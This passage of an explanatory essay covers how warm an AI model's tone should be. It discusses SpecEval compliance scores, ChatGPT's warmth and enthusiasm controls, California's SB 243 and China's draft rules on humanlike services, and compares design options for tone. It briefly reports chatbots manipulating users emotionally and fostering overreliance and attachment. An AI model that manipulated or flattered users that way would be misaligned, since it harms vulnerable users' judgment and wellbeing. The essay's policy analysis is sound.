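Models do not always follow the norms their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with automated judges and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution Anthropic had at the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Both models are now old, and these averages cover many rules unrelated to tone. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec.

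### Tone settings

OpenAI responded to the disagreement over tone partly by letting users choose. It added styles such as Professional and Quirky in November 2025, and on 19 December it announced separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* notes that some users were already complaining about the tone of the new GPT-5.2.

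Each control offers more, less or the default. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates these settings with tips for a job interview. The warmer answer begins "You've got this" and recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The cooler one recommends researching the company, practising answers, preparing examples and questions, and confirming the logistics. OpenAI says that lowering the warmth should leave an answer just as complete, but here the cooler answer contains advice that the warmer one lacks. The examples are too short to show how the product behaves, but they show that changing the tone can easily change the content too.

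OpenAI also kept adjusting the default. According to its release notes, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" on 10 February. In March it reduced teasing phrases such as "If you want…" in GPT-5.3 Instant, which resemble the offers to continue that researchers count as a marker of warmth. The assistant's manner therefore changes several times a year, even for users who never open the settings menu.

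### Laws on emotional style

Lawmakers have so far focused more on companionship and dependence than on wording. California's companion chatbot act, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. As signed, it covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users known to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. The act does not limit a chatbot's use of praise, sympathy or emoji.

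China's rules on humanlike interactive services come closer to regulating emotional style. The Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft for comment in December 2025, covering services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. It bars providers from designing these services to addict users or replace human contact, prohibits emotional manipulation, and requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The final wording may differ. The draft would still allow a friendly greeting, and a regulator would have to decide when friendliness becomes manipulation.

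### Comparing the options

Developers therefore still have a wide choice. The four main options can be combined, and OpenAI uses elements of all of them.

| Option | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| One moderate default | A four-week trial of five strengths of relationship-seeking | Friendly wording alone |
| A user setting | No known trial | Effects on reliance and attachment |
| Tone matched to the task | Tests of model accuracy, with mixed results | Effects on users |
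| Warm wording with a firm stance | Experiments with prepared replies | Effects over weeks of use |

In Kirk's trial, attachment was highest at the moderate relationship-seeking setting, so a moderate default may not be the cautious choice. Friendly wording alone might not have this effect, but developers can't assume that the risk falls in proportion to friendliness.

Letting users set an assistant's warmth accommodates different tastes and partly answers the complaint that warmth influences people who didn't choose it. The setting is less useful for preventing overreliance and attachment. Lonely people may be the most likely to choose extra warmth, and the settings menu describes how replies will sound without mentioning any effect on reliance. The same setting also applies to every kind of conversation. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer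 who used ChatGPT for both data analysis and idle chat wanted different personalities for different chats. A fair trial of the setting would give it to some users at random, then compare how often users with and without it accepted wrong answers and how attached they became.

Matching tone to the task would address the reviewer's complaint and offer warmth where the case for it is strongest. But the assistant has to recognise the task, which is hard when a message mixes a practical question with distress. If it misjudges such a message, it could be brisk with someone who needs sympathy.

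Warm wording with a firm stance has the most direct support from experiments on people, since warm criticism worked about as well as neutral criticism in Cheng and colleagues' study. But it is hard to get a model trained for warmth to stay firm. A firm stance also doesn't prevent attachment. People often value a friend who is kind and honest, and a chatbot that was both might be harder to give up than one that only flattered them.
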